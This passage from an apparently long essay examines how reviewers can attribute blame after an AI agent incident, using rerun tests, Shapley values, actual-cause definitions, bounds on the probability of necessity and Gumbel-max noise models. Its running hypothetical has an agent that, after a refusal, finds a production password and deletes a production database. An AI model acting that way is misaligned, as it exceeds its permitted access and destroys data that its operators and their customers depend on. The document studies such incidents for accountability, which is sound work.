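The test has no placebo control, so a useless repair can pass by luck. If the agent would succeed with probability *r* anyway, and the tries are independent, a useless repair succeeds at least once in *K* tries with probability 1 − (1 − *r*)^*K*. When *r* is 20%, this probability is 67% with five tries and 49% with three, the number Bonagiri and colleagues used. With three tries per step, about five steps of a ten-step run would count as responsible by luck. In the database case, *r* is 70% from the saved state, so a correction that changed nothing would pass 97% of the time with three tries.

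This calculation applies when the agent continues at random after the repair. On a benchmark of programming tasks, Bonagiri and colleagues re-executed the repaired runs deterministically, which removes this source of luck. On their other three benchmarks, they predicted the outcome instead of re-executing the run. They report 555 repairs out of 1,299 failures, and 354 of those repairs came from these three benchmarks. Taking the best of three predictions creates a similar problem, because one overoptimistic prediction is enough for a step to be labeled responsible.

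The method can still help reviewers generate candidate repairs. They would then test the chosen repair in fresh reruns and compare its average success with a placebo's.

### Harms with more than one cause

All these tests change one step at a time, which can mislead when two mistakes combine. In a variant of the database case, the agent wrongly adds the production server to two lists of servers, first list A and later list B, and then runs a cleanup script that reads both.

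If the script deletes data from every server on either list, each mistake alone was enough to destroy the database. Correcting only one list would not have saved it, because the server would still have been on the other. Neither mistake passes the but-for test, although together they caused the loss. If the script deletes data only from servers on both lists, correcting either list would have saved the database. Both mistakes then pass the test, and counting each as fully responsible gives a total of 200%.

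Shah divides responsibility among the agent's steps with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing a joint result among contributors. The calculation starts with every step redrawn at random, then fixes the steps one by one at what the agent actually did and measures how much each adds to the probability of harm. A step's share is its average contribution over all possible orders of fixing the steps.

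Suppose the agent, deciding afresh, makes each mistake with a probability of 30%, independently of the other. If the script needs both mistakes to cause harm, the probability of harm is 9% with neither mistake held in place, 30% with one and 100% with both. Each mistake adds 21 points when held in place first and 70 when held second, so its share is the average, 45.5 points. These numbers correspond to Shah's synthetic test, where the estimated shares were 0.44 and 0.45. If either mistake is enough to cause harm, the probability is 51% with neither held in place and 100% with one or both, so each share is 24.5 points.

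| | Script needs both mistakes | Either mistake is enough |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test on each mistake | Both pass | Both fail |
| Fall in harm if the agent decides again from list A onward | 91 points | 49 points |
| Fall in harm if it decides again only at list B | 70 points | 0 points |
| Step named by the point-of-commitment rule | List B | List A |
| Shapley share of each mistake | 45.5 points | 24.5 points |

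The point-of-commitment rule selects one mistake in each column, although the two mistakes play identical roles in the script. The selected mistake differs between the columns only because the agent filled in list A first. The Shapley value treats the mistakes equally, but its shares measure average changes in risk, not the probability that correcting one list would have saved the database in this run.

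### Actual causes

Bonagiri and colleagues say that Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition of actual cause inspired their score, but their test is still a but-for test with several tries. Halpern and Pearl designed their definition for cases where the but-for test fails. Roughly, an event is an actual cause of a harm if both occurred and some way of fixing other parts of the situation makes the harm depend on the event. The harm must also still follow from the event under those fixed conditions, and the cause must include nothing superfluous.

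For the script that needs only one list, a reviewer can suppose that list B had been correct. The loss then depends on list A, so the mistake in list A is an actual cause. By the same reasoning, so is the mistake in list B. Halpern's revised definition allows other factors to be fixed only at their actual values. Under that definition, the two mistakes together are the cause, and each is part of it.

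Halpern and Pearl's definition also handles backup causes. Suppose the agent deleted the database at noon, and a faulty scheduled job would have deleted it at midnight. Under the but-for test, the agent's command isn't a cause of the loss, because the data would have been gone by the next day anyway. The definition lets the reviewer hold fixed the fact that the job deleted nothing. The database would then have survived without the agent's command, so the command is an actual cause and the job isn't.

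To apply the definition, a reviewer needs a full structural causal model and the values of the noise terms in this run. These are easy to get for the script, since its code specifies how the lists determine what it deletes. They are harder to get for an agent's decisions. If list A had been correct, the agent might have copied from it and got list B right too, or it might have made the second mistake anyway. Reruns can show how often each happens, but not which would have happened in the original run.

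The choice of variables can also change the verdict. Suppose the engineer on duty would have approved the delete request without reading it. In the coarse model harm = *f*(policy, *U*), the missing confirmation rule is not a cause, because there is no other variable to hold fixed and adding the rule would not have prevented the deletion. Suppose the reviewer then adds a variable for the engineer's approval. In the actual run, nobody gave approval because nobody asked for it. If the reviewer holds that fact fixed and adds the rule, the agent waits for approval, never receives it, and does not delete the database. The missing rule is now an actual cause, even though the engineer would have approved the deletion if asked. A finding of actual cause therefore does not show that the rule would have prevented the deletion, since that still depends on what the engineer would have done.

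## What unlimited reruns still leave open

Even if the reviewers of the database deletion could rerun the agent forever and learn both harm rates from the saved state exactly, they could not calculate the probability of necessity, which here is the probability that the confirmation rule would have prevented the deletion in the run where it happened. But the two rates do limit that probability, sometimes tightly enough to settle a dispute.

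### From two rates to a range

The harm rate is *p* under the actual policy and *q* under the alternative. The table below gives the shares of the four types of run from the coin example, where *x* is the share of runs with harm under the actual policy only. The alternative would have prevented the harm in those runs. The rows and columns must add up to the measured rates, so *x* determines the other three shares.

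| | Harm under the alternative | No harm under the alternative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm under the actual policy | *p* − *x* | *x* | *p* |
| No harm under the actual policy | *q* − *p* + *x* | 1 − *q* − *x* | 1 − *p* |
| Total | *q* | 1 − *q* | 1 |

No share can be negative, so *x* must be at least 0 and at least *p* − *q*, and at most *p* and at most 1 − *q*. The probability of necessity is *x*/*p*, the fraction of harmful runs that the alternative would have saved. Dividing the limits on *x* by *p* gives

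max(0, 1 − *q*/*p*) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, (1 − *q*)/*p*)

*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2000) shows that this range is sharp. For every value in the range, some model has that value and produces exactly the measured rates, so narrowing the range requires another kind of data or an added assumption.

In the database case, 300 of every 1,000 runs end in a deletion under the actual policy and 200 do under the confirmation rule. If those 200 are all among the 300, the rule saves 100 of the 300 databases, and the probability of necessity is one third. If the 200 are entirely different runs, the rule saves all 300 and the probability is one, but the rule also causes 200 new deletions. Most engineers would find the second possibility far-fetched and put the answer near one third, based on their understanding of how confirmation works rather than on the reruns. The next section covers assumptions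 that turn such an understanding into a single value. Without such assumptions, a court cannot decide whether the rule would more likely than not have saved the database.

### Where the range closes

Other pairs of rates give very different ranges.

| *p* | *q* | Probability of necessity | Would the alternative more likely than not have prevented the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 33% to 100% | Undecided |
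| 30% | 12% | 60% to 100% | Yes |
| 30% | 0% | 100% | Yes |
| 100% | 20% | 80% | Yes |
| 90% | 60% | 33% to 44% | No |
| 30% | 35% | 0% to 100% | Undecided |

If *q* is zero, harm never follows under the alternative, so the alternative would have prevented this harm. The withheld production password was such a case. If *p* is 100%, every run from the saved state ends in harm, so reviewers learn nothing about this run's luck from its harmful outcome. The probability of necessity is then 1 − *q*.

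Reviewers can sometimes reach this second case by restarting the agent at the first deviation, which is the delete command if the agent does not know about the confirmation rule. From there the actual policy deletes the database every time, so reviewers would only need to count how often a deletion still followed with the rule switched on. If it followed in two thirds of those reruns, the probability of necessity would be exactly one third. But they would need a saved or rebuilt state from that point, and the result would depend almost entirely on the stand-in for the engineer. Restarting later doesn't help when reviewers want to test a different model or prompt, because that agent might have acted differently before the restart point.

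The rates in the last row of the table don't show whether the alternative would have prevented the deletion in the original run. Suppose the alternative is a different model that deletes the database in 35% of reruns. Its 350 deletions per 1,000 runs could include all 300 of the original model's deletions or none of them. The company would be foolish to switch to this model, but the model might still have saved the database in that run.

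It is much easier to show from harm rates that a safeguard would probably have worked than to rule this out. If the harm rate is 30% without the safeguard (*p*), a rate below 15% with it (*q*) is enough to show that it would probably have worked, but ruling this out takes a *q* above 85%. If the safeguard does not raise the harm rate, ruling out that it would probably have worked is possible only when *p* is above two thirds. So a company that skipped a safeguard usually can't show from harm rates alone that it would probably have made no difference.

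### More reruns, same range

Real reviewers have a limited number of reruns, so they also face sampling error. Suppose 293 reruns per arm, the number from the earlier calculation, gave rates of 30% and 20%. The lower end of the range would have a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 50%. With a hundred times as many reruns, the interval would shrink to between 31% and 35%. The upper end would be 100% in both cases. More reruns would make the estimate of the lower end more precise, but the answer could still lie anywhere between about 33% and 100%.

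Each rerun uses one policy, so it improves the estimate of a row total or a column total in the two-by-two table. To learn about the individual cells, reviewers would have to see the outcomes under both policies for the same chance events. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (Dawid, Musio and Fienberg, 2013) describes the result as an uncertain interval within which a probability must lie. More data removes only the uncertainty about the interval's endpoints. Reviewers would still have a range instead of a single value, and it would still be a range for a probability, not a definite answer about the incident.

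An analyst can hide the range without meaning to by starting with a prior (a probability distribution that expresses initial beliefs) over the shares of the four types and updating it with the reruns. The software will return a neat distribution for the probability of necessity, but Dawid, Musio and Fienberg point out that the data change only the beliefs about the two rates. For any given pair of rates, beliefs about how the runs divide among the types stay the same. Even after a million reruns, the prior still determines where the analyst's estimate falls within the range.

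A review with a modest number of reruns should therefore report a range that allows for sampling error at both ends. Zhang and colleagues note that the usual method makes this range wider than necessary if the aim is to cover the probability of necessity itself. When the range is wide, that probability can't be near both ends at once, so a 95% interval needs a margin of only about 1.64 standard errors at each end instead of 1.96.

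### Facts that narrow the range

Reviewers can narrow the range by learning more about the run. Suppose the engineer on duty is dealing with another alert about half the time. When busy, the engineer approves every request, and the harm rate under the confirmation rule is 30%. When free, the engineer approves only one dangerous request in three, and the rate is 10%. The average is still 20%. If the company's records show that the engineer was free that night, the reviewers can use the 10% rate. The range becomes two thirds to one, so the rule would more likely than not have saved the database. If nobody knows whether the engineer was free, the range stays at one third to one.

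Splitting the runs into groups can help even when nobody knows which group the run under review belonged to, provided the suspected cause has opposite effects in different groups. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, harm follows in 25% of cases with the suspected cause and 45% without it, so the overall rates alone allow a probability of necessity anywhere from 0% to 100%. But the cases fall into two equal groups. Harm follows in 40% of first-group cases with the cause and 10% without it, compared with 10% and 80% in the second group. Of every 200 cases with the cause, 50 end in harm, 40 of them in the first group. At least 30 of those 40 would have avoided harm without the cause, so the probability of necessity is at least 30 in 50, or 60%. The cause therefore probably produced any given harm that followed it, even though it lowers the overall harm rate.

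Data on an intermediate step can lower the upper end of the range. Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017), in *The Probability of Causation*, work through a trial in which 30% of people with a headache recover after taking aspirin and 12% recover without it. For someone who took aspirin and recovered, the probability that aspirin was necessary lies between 60% and 100%. If the whole effect passes through one intermediate step, and the researchers have measured how often that step occurs and leads to recovery, the upper end can fall, to 76% with the figures in their example. The lower end stays at 60%. An agent's connection to the production server could be such a step if the alternative policy could affect the deletion only by changing whether the agent connects.

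### When people chose the policy

Reruns from the saved state avoid one complication. The actual policy was already in force at that point, so nobody chose it in response to the chance events that came afterwards. In the logs of teams that chose for themselves whether to use the confirmation rule, hidden causes may have influenced that choice. Tian and Pearl give a second formula for when analysts have both such logs and an experiment that imposes each policy regardless of the work:

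max(0, (*H* − *q*)/*h*) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, (1 − *q* − *s*)/*h*)

*q* is the harm rate when the experimenters impose the alternative policy on every run. The other three quantities are shares of all logged runs. *H* is the share that ended in harm, whichever policy was used, *h* is the share that used the actual policy and ended in harm, and *s* is the share that used the alternative and ended without harm.

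In the earlier table of 2,000 logged runs, 248 ended in a deletion, including 84 with the rule off, so *H* is 12.4% and *h* is 4.2%. Another 836 had the rule on and ended safely, so *s* is 41.8%. If imposing the rule on all the work gives a harm rate of 11%, the formula gives a range of one third to one. Putting the log's raw deletion rates into the simple formula would give a range of zero to one, because the rule appears to double deletions in the log.

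Combining the two kinds of data can even narrow the range to a single value. Tian and Pearl imagine a lawsuit over a drug. In an experiment, 16 of every 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 without it, which alone looks like weak evidence against the manufacturer. Outside the experiment, half of patients choose the drug, and 2 in 1,000 users die, compared with 28 in 1,000 non-users. The experiment implies that if nobody took the drug, 14 in every 1,000 patients would die. Non-users are half of all patients, so their deaths already account for all 14, and no user would have died without the drug. The drug must therefore have killed every user who died, which makes the probability of necessity 100%.

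Tian and Pearl say they contrived these numbers, and the conclusion is sensitive to small changes in them. If 15 patients per 1,000 instead of 14 had died without the drug in the experiment, the range would be 0% to 100%. The method also requires the experiment and the records to describe the same population, but reruns from one saved state and logs from a whole company describe different ones.

### The case for dropping the question

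*Causal inference without counterfactuals* (Dawid, 2000) objects that nobody can observe what would have happened under another treatment or test assumptions about it, yet analysts' conclusions may depend on those assumptions. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (Dawid and Senn, 2023) calls a recent proposal to choose medical treatments using counterfactual quantities "dangerously misguided".

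Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, add that minimising counterfactual harm can make a doctor's preferences circular. They compare three hypothetical ways of managing tuberculosis, with six outcomes ranked from death (1) to a cure without side effects (6).

| Treatment | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| None | Rank 1 in 1/6 of patients, rank 4 in 5/6 |
| Strong antibiotics | Rank 2 in 1/2, rank 5 in 1/2 |
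| Weak antibiotics | Rank 3 in 5/6, rank 6 in 1/6 |

At least half of patients would do better on strong antibiotics than on none, and at least half would do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two thirds would do better on no treatment than on weak antibiotics. A doctor who switched treatments whenever the new one would help at least as many patients as it harmed could go from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, which are worse than no treatment by the same test. Sawant and Stensrud recommend assigning a value to each outcome and comparing averages, which always gives a consistent order and needs no untestable assumption.

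These are good reasons not to choose policies by counterfactual harm. When the only outcomes are harm and no harm, the confirmation rule saves more runs than it spoils exactly when it lowers the harm rate, so the operator needs only the harm rates with and without the rule. The circle cannot arise in that case either, though it could if the operator ranked outcomes by how much data the company recovered. But all three papers are mainly about choosing what to do next, which is not what a court has to decide.

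### Replies from law and responsibility

Dawid himself gives the legal reply in later work. A woman with heart disease who sues the maker of a diet drug is asking whether the drug caused her own illness, and Dawid, Musio and Fienberg accept that some form of counterfactual reasoning appears unavoidable in her case. They conclude that her question may have no well-determined answer, and that statisticians should give the court a range. Dawid, Musio and Murtas sympathize with a judge who must rule on the balance of probabilities when the evidence puts the probability of causation between 0.4 and 0.8.

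Courts can still rule when the evidence is inconclusive. If the customers bear the burden of proof and the range is one third to one, they have not proved that the missing rule caused their loss, so they lose without other evidence.

Courts also help decide what an outcome should be compared with. When American authorities sued tobacco companies for the cost of treating smokers, the companies could argue that smokers die early and so save health services money. Dawid, Musio and Fienberg report that courts have usually refused to hear this defence. As a matter of policy, they compare what happened with a world in which people live just as long but are healthier. A company whose agent deleted a database might argue that its engineer would have approved the request without reading it. If a court instead compared the deletion with what a careful engineer would have done, reviewers would need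 the harm rate for such an engineer.

People also care about responsibility outside court. A company may feel that it owes more to a customer whose data it could have saved than to one whose data would have been lost anyway. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) proves that such preferences can be coherent, and argues that statisticians should not tell decision-makers which ethical judgments or legal requirements to adopt. The proof answers the charge that these preferences are irrational, but it doesn't help anyone find out which customers' data could have been saved.

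### Are these claims really untestable?

In *Comment*, a reply published alongside Dawid's 2000 paper, Pearl argued that run-specific claims can be tested. He interpreted "aspirin cured my headache" as a prediction that aspirin is more likely than average to cure this person's next headache, which researchers can check by following people over time. He also argued that if a conclusion has practical consequences, those consequences can be used to test the assumptions behind it.

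The aspirin test works only if the relevant noise stays the same from one headache to the next. Body chemistry may stay the same, but a language model's random choice of words is new in every run, so the luck in one run can't be used to predict the next. The test might work for the engineer's habits. The argument from consequences is weaker still. A ruling that the company must pay has large consequences for both sides, but they would look the same even if the rule would have failed.

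Dawid's other objection was that Pearl's models treat every outcome as fixed in advance by hidden variables that may not exist. Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, agrees that some systems have no realistic model of that kind, but shows how to define counterfactuals for them. The method requires a model that includes every relevant cause. Beckers considers this possible for computer programs, including AI systems, but such a model would be much harder to build for an incident that also involves an engineer and a busy server. However, Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, prove that without further assumptions the range is the same whether the chance is real or only reflects missing information.

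Watson and Beckers also argue that a range can settle a decision without narrowing to a single value. They discuss a trial in which 49% of patients recover with a treatment and 21% without it. A cautious doctor will treat only if the patients who benefit outnumber those who are harmed by more than three to one, which here requires that the treatment harm fewer than 14% of patients. The trial alone allows up to 21%, so the doctor cannot decide. Dawid and Senn had added records of patients who chose for themselves and showed that the share harmed still has no single value. By Watson and Beckers' calculation, however, the trial and the records together put that share at no more than about 12%, so the doctor can treat. With a different set of records, the limit was 16% and the doctor still could not decide.

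A court's threshold of one half works the same way. If the company's records showed the engineer was free that night, the customers' lawyers could make their case without any assumption about noise.

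## Choosing a noise model and seeing what it implies

Given the two harm rates, the probability that the confirmation rule would have saved the database is between one third and one. To get a single number, a reviewer has to add a noise model, which is an assumption about how the same chance factors would have affected the outcome under a different action. One common noise model gives one third and another gives 80%. These answers fall on opposite sides of a court's threshold of one half, and more reruns would not help the reviewer choose between them.

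### One draw of luck for both policies

Under monotonicity, the safer policy never causes harm in a case where the other policy would not have. This puts the probability of necessity at the bottom of the range, 1 − *q*/*p*, or one third.

A simple structural causal model with this property gives each run a single number *U*, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent deletes the database if *U* is below 0.30 under the actual policy, or below 0.20 under the rule. Runs with *U* below 0.20 therefore end in deletion under both policies, and the rule prevents deletion only in runs with *U* between 0.20 and 0.30.

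This is easy to believe of a safeguard that can only remove options, such as a withheld permission, but less obvious for one that changes what the agent does next. If an engineer refuses a legitimate deletion in the test database, the agent may look for another way to finish the task and find the production password.

### Four outcomes in two orders

Monotonicity covers outcomes that are either good or bad, but a single step in an agent's run can have dozens of possible outcomes, such as the commands it might issue, with no natural order. In *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, Oberst and Sontag (2019) looked for an assumption that would cover such cases. They wanted to find patients who would have fared differently under a new treatment policy, so that doctors could review their records.

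They explain the difficulty with an example in which a different action changes the probabilities of four outcomes.

| Outcome | Action taken | Other action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 30% | 25% |
| 4 | 20% | 50% |

A program can draw from such a list by laying the outcomes end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and picking a random point. Suppose it lays them out in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 and outcome 2 occurs, so the point must lie between 0.25 and 0.50. Under the other action, outcome 1 has probability zero and outcome 2 takes the first quarter of the line, so the same point falls in outcome 3. If the program had used the order 1, 2, 4, 3, the point would have fallen in outcome 4. Both orders produce every outcome at the right rate, so no experiment can distinguish them.

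The switch to outcome 3 looks wrong, because the other action makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves outcome 2 as likely as before. Oberst and Sontag rule it out with an assumption they call counterfactual stability. An observed outcome *i* can change to another outcome *j* only if

*p*′ⱼ / *p*ⱼ > *p*′ᵢ / *p*ᵢ

where *p* is an outcome's probability under the action taken and *p*′ its probability under the other one. The ratio is 1 for outcome 2, 0.83 for outcome 3 and 2.5 for outcome 4. Outcome 2 can therefore stay as it was or become outcome 4, but it cannot become outcome 3. With only two outcomes, stability implies monotonicity.

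### The Gumbel-max mechanism

Stability narrows the possibilities without giving a number. For that, Oberst and Sontag chose a particular mechanism, based on a known method of drawing random outcomes. It adds noise to the logarithm of each outcome's probability and picks the outcome with the highest total:

outcome = the *k* with the largest log *p*ₖ + *g*ₖ, where *g*ₖ = −log(−log *u*ₖ)

Each *u*ₖ is a separate random number between 0 and 1, and the noise *g*ₖ follows a Gumbel distribution, so each outcome wins with exactly its own probability. To find the counterfactual, the analyst keeps the noise and substitutes the new probabilities. The original winner can lose only to an outcome that has become more likely relative to it, so the mechanism satisfies stability.

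The analyst knows which outcome won but not the noise that made it win. The simplest method is to draw many sets of noise, keep those that reproduce the observed outcome, and apply the new probabilities to them. A faster method uses the fact that the winning total follows the same standard Gumbel distribution whichever outcome wins. The analyst draws that total first, then draws the losing totals from Gumbel distributions cut off at its value, and subtracts each outcome's log-probability from its total to recover the noise.

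In the database case, about 300 of every 1,000 sets of noise reproduce the deletion. With the rule's probabilities, about 200 of those 300 still lead to a deletion and 100 don't, so the answer is again one third. With two outcomes, only the difference between the two noise terms matters, so a single random draw is compared with two thresholds, as under monotonicity. The agent deletes under the actual policy if deletion's noise term exceeds the other by more than 0.85, and under the rule if it does so by more than 1.39.

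For more than two outcomes, Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, derived the probability that outcome *i* wins under both actions:

1 / (1 + Σ max(*p*ⱼ/*p*ᵢ, *p*′ⱼ/*p*′ᵢ)), summed over the other outcomes *j*

For outcome 2 in the example, this probability is 1 / (1 + 1 + 1.2 + 2), or 19.2%. Outcome 2 occurs 25% of the time, so when it has occurred, there is a 77% chance that it would also have occurred under the other action and a 23% chance that outcome 4 would have occurred instead.

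### A policy that seemed to save lives

Oberst and Sontag tried the method on simulated patients with sepsis. The simulator tracks heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose, and doctors can give antibiotics, drugs to raise blood pressure, or mechanical ventilation. A patient dies if three or more of these four measurements are abnormal at once, and goes home when all four are normal and treatment has stopped. One in five patients has diabetes, which makes glucose fluctuate more.

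A policy with access to all the data treated 1,000 of these patients and performed well. The researchers then deleted glucose and diabetes from the records, estimated the patients' chances from what remained, and trained a new policy on those estimates. The new policy did worse than the old one in the simulator, but it scored better on two standard methods of evaluating it from the records and on the counterfactual method. By the counterfactual method's estimate, in about 10% of the records, a patient who had died would most likely have gone home under the new policy.

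The problem showed up in the record of one patient, whose treatment the new policy would have stopped while their glucose was dangerously low. The estimates made this look safe because most patients with three normal visible signs had gone home once treatment stopped. All five counterfactual runs for this patient ended in discharge.

The researchers meant the method to pick out cases for a doctor to check, and it did that well, but its result would have been badly wrong as a finding about this patient. The error came from the estimated probabilities, which a noise model cannot correct. A reviewer who takes harm rates from a simulator with a missing variable can make the same mistake under any noise model.

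*Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez, 2021) uses the same mechanism to search for a better course of action that differs from the actual one in at most a set number of steps. The researchers tested the method partly on data from cognitive behavioural therapy. Reviewers could use such a search to decide which alternatives to rerun, but should not report its predicted improvement as a finding, because the search selects whatever looks best under the assumed mechanism.

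### What stability leaves open

The 77% in the four-outcome example depends on the Gumbel-max mechanism as well as on stability. In another stable model, patients with outcome 2 would always have kept it, and only patients with outcome 1 or 3 would have switched to outcome 4. Oberst and Sontag had left open whether any other general mechanism was stable. *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models* (Haugh and Singal, 2022) showed that at least one other is.

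Haugh and Singal also found that stability can allow results it seems designed to exclude. In their example, a treatment raises the chance of the best outcome from 50% to 60%, lowers the chance of a middling one from 30% to 20%, and leaves the chance of a bad one at 20%. Even if doctors know that the treatment never makes anyone worse, stability allows a bad outcome under treatment for an untreated patient who had the middling one, because bad outcomes have become more likely relative to middling ones. They conclude that analysts need specific knowledge of the subject to justify assuming stability.

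The Gumbel-max answer also depends on how reviewers label the outcomes. Suppose they split the harmless runs in the database case into those where the agent finishes the task and those that end with it still waiting for a reply.

| Outcome | Actual policy | Confirmation rule |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the production database | 30% | 20% |
| Finishes the task | 70% | 30% |
| Ends waiting for an answer | 0% | 50% |

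Lorberbom and colleagues' formula now gives a 43% probability that the rule would have saved the database, instead of 33%. The rule also causes new deletions in about 3% of runs, so monotonicity no longer holds. The deletion rates have not changed, and the reviewers have only divided the harmless runs into more categories.

Lorberbom and colleagues prefer to train a mechanism for a chosen goal, such as estimating the difference between two treatments with as little variance as possible. This can save a lot of computation when the goal is an average, since every valid mechanism gives the same average. But low variance is not evidence of what would have happened to a particular patient or database.

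### Drawing chance again

All of these mechanisms assume that the alternative run would have had the same noise as the original. Watson and Beckers argue that this is a mistake if the process is irreducibly random, because no hidden value then determines what would have happened under the other policy, and the outcome would have been drawn anew. If the model also includes every cause of the harm, the probability of necessity is 1 − *q*. In the database case that is 80%, the share of reruns under the confirmation rule in which the database survives.

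*Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2024) introduced an approach in which an outcome stays the same if all its causes stay the same, so leaving the policy unchanged would have led to the same result. The outcome is drawn again only if at least one of its causes changes.

This has odd consequences. A rule that cut deletions from 30% of runs to 29.9% would have saved this database with probability 70.1%. A model that deletes the database in 35% of runs would have saved it with probability 65%, even though it deletes it more often than the original. Any alternative with a harm rate below one half would pass the but-for test.

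A defender can answer that chance works this way. A gambler who lost on one spin of a roulette wheel would probably have lost less on a luckier one, and any delay would have meant a different spin. That seems right for roulette, but it is much less convincing for a deletion that began with a wrong server address, because the address would still have been wrong under most alternatives.

### When a cause is missing

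Watson and Beckers's single number requires a model that includes every cause of the harm. If a hidden cause affects the outcome under both policies, the deletion is evidence about that cause, and reviewers have to take that evidence into account.

Suppose the test server is slow in half of all runs, which makes the agent more likely to try the production password. Under the actual policy, the agent deletes the database in 50% of slow runs and 10% of fast ones. Under the rule, it does so in 35% and 5%. The overall rates are still 30% and 20%. But five in six of the deletions under the actual policy happen in slow runs, where the database would have survived under the rule 65% of the time. The rest happen in fast runs, where it would have survived 95% of the time. The probability of necessity is therefore 70%, but a reviewer who did not know about the slow server would have put it at 80%.

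A reviewer who knows nothing about the hidden causes is again left with the range of one third to one. Watson and Beckers narrow it with assumptions that make sense only if some randomness remains after all the hidden causes are fixed. Stochastic monotonicity, which is weaker than monotonicity, allows the safeguard to turn out worse in a particular run by bad luck, but not to raise the probability of harm in any hidden state. Their margin condition requires that harm be neither nearly certain nor nearly impossible in any hidden state under either policy. In the database case, these assumptions give the following ranges.

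| Assumption about hidden causes | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|
| None | 33% to 100% |
| The rule never raises the probability of deletion | 33% to 85% |
| The probability of deletion is always between 6% and 94% | 50% to 91% |
| The probability of deletion is always between 10% and 90% | 60% to 87% |
| No cause is missing | 80% |

Under the margin condition, even a margin of only 6% raises the lower end just above one half, which would be enough to decide a lawsuit.

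Watson and Beckers warn that a margin set too high can produce a range that excludes the true value. Data can rule out some margins but can't confirm which one is right. In a test based on census records, Watson and Beckers hid people's ages and calculated the probability that a degree had been necessary for a high income. The correct margin was about 12%, and using it cut the width of the range from 34 percentage points to 7, but the data were compatible with margins of up to about 16%. They advise showing how the range changes with the margin.

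They also consider a limit on how strongly hidden causes influenced the choice of policy. This limit helps with logs from teams that chose their own rules, but adds nothing to reruns in which the reviewers impose the policy. *Nondeterministic* models can also cover runs with many decisions. *Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) demonstrates this on the sepsis simulation, with a hidden cause that lasts for the whole run.

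### When the noise sits in known code

This problem seems avoidable for a language model's choice of words, because programmers wrote the code that makes the choice. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and software called a sampler picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the company kept the sampler's random numbers, reviewers could in principle change the prompt and reuse them.

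The result still depends on the type of sampler. A sampler that lays the tokens out on a line produces text with the same statistics as one that adds Gumbel noise, but the two can choose different tokens when the probabilities change. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) therefore gave two small open models a Gumbel-max sampler and saved the state of the random number generator at every token. To find out what would have followed a different word, they changed the word, recreated the noise from the saved states and let the model continue.

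In one test, researchers took a model's story about a Captain Lyra who searches for a golden island, changed her name to Maeve, and regenerated the story. With fresh noise, it departed from the original within a few words, whereas reusing the original noise kept it the same for more than a sentence. That version still ended differently, with Maeve reunited with a lost love, while Lyra had lost everything. Across 4,000 altered answers, reusing the original noise also kept the text closer to the original on average than fresh noise did. Many deployed models exclude unlikely tokens before sampling. The method then no longer guarantees stability, although reusing the noise still kept the text closer to the original in the tests.

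If nobody saved the noise, analysts can infer it from the text. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) does this by drawing sets of Gumbel noise that would have produced the observed words. If the deployed model used a different kind of sampler, that noise never existed, and the reviewer has assumed a noise model, as with the patients.

Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, objects that replacing the sampler answers neither of two sensible questions. The first is what the actual computer would have done, which depends on the sampler and random number generator it used. The second is what the model would have produced if sampling is treated as truly random, as its designers intended, and it can be answered by running the model again with the new prompt. This works with any hosted model. Gumbel noise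 biases the output toward text close to the original, which suits some purposes but makes it harder to find a change that would have led to a different result.

*Gumbel Machine* (2026) makes that preference adjustable. The method generates new versions of a student's writing for a different target score, and a setting controls how strongly the recorded noise keeps each new version close to the original. This is sensible in a writing tool, but in a post-incident review it would let an analyst change the verdict by changing the setting.

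If the company has kept the sampler's code and random state, reviewers should reuse them unchanged, because a claim about this run concerns the sampler that produced it. This still covers only the model's own choices. In the database case, the chance event that matters most after the first deviation is the engineer's reply, which did not come from a sampler.

### Adding the environment

*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) tried to cover both the agent and its environment. In the experiments, a language model turns an operator's request into settings for a mobile phone base station, such as the number of users and how the station shares capacity among them. A network emulator, used in place of the real network, returns data speeds and delays, and the model writes a report. The researchers wanted to know what the report would have contained if the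 operator had asked for something else.

The agent's noise is known because it is recorded from a Gumbel-max sampler, but the environment's noise has to be inferred. A neural network was trained to estimate which random conditions in a simplified simulator would best explain the measurements, and the simulator was then run under those conditions with the agent's new settings.

They compared the results with the "true" counterfactual in 100 test cases. The average error in data speed was 0.15, compared with 0.28 for a fresh run of the full emulator that ignored what had happened the first time. For delay, the errors were 0.35 and 0.52. GPT-4, acting as a judge, picked the counterfactual report as the closest match in 92 of the 100 cases.

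The method can also produce several candidate reports, enough to include an acceptable one with a chosen probability. To set this up, the researchers need cases where they already know the true counterfactual, which they get by rerunning the emulator with the new request and the same random seed. This is impossible with a real network, and even in the emulator it assumes that the same seed reproduces the same random conditions. That assumption may not hold, because the operator's changes included adding users, which can alter how many random numbers a program draws and how it uses them.

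### Why a shared seed is a noise model

A program normally takes the random numbers from a seed in order, whatever it needs them for. In *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026) use a toy disease simulation to show what can go wrong. The first number decides whether person 1 becomes infected. If so, the second number sets the incubation period, and the third decides whether person 2 becomes infected.

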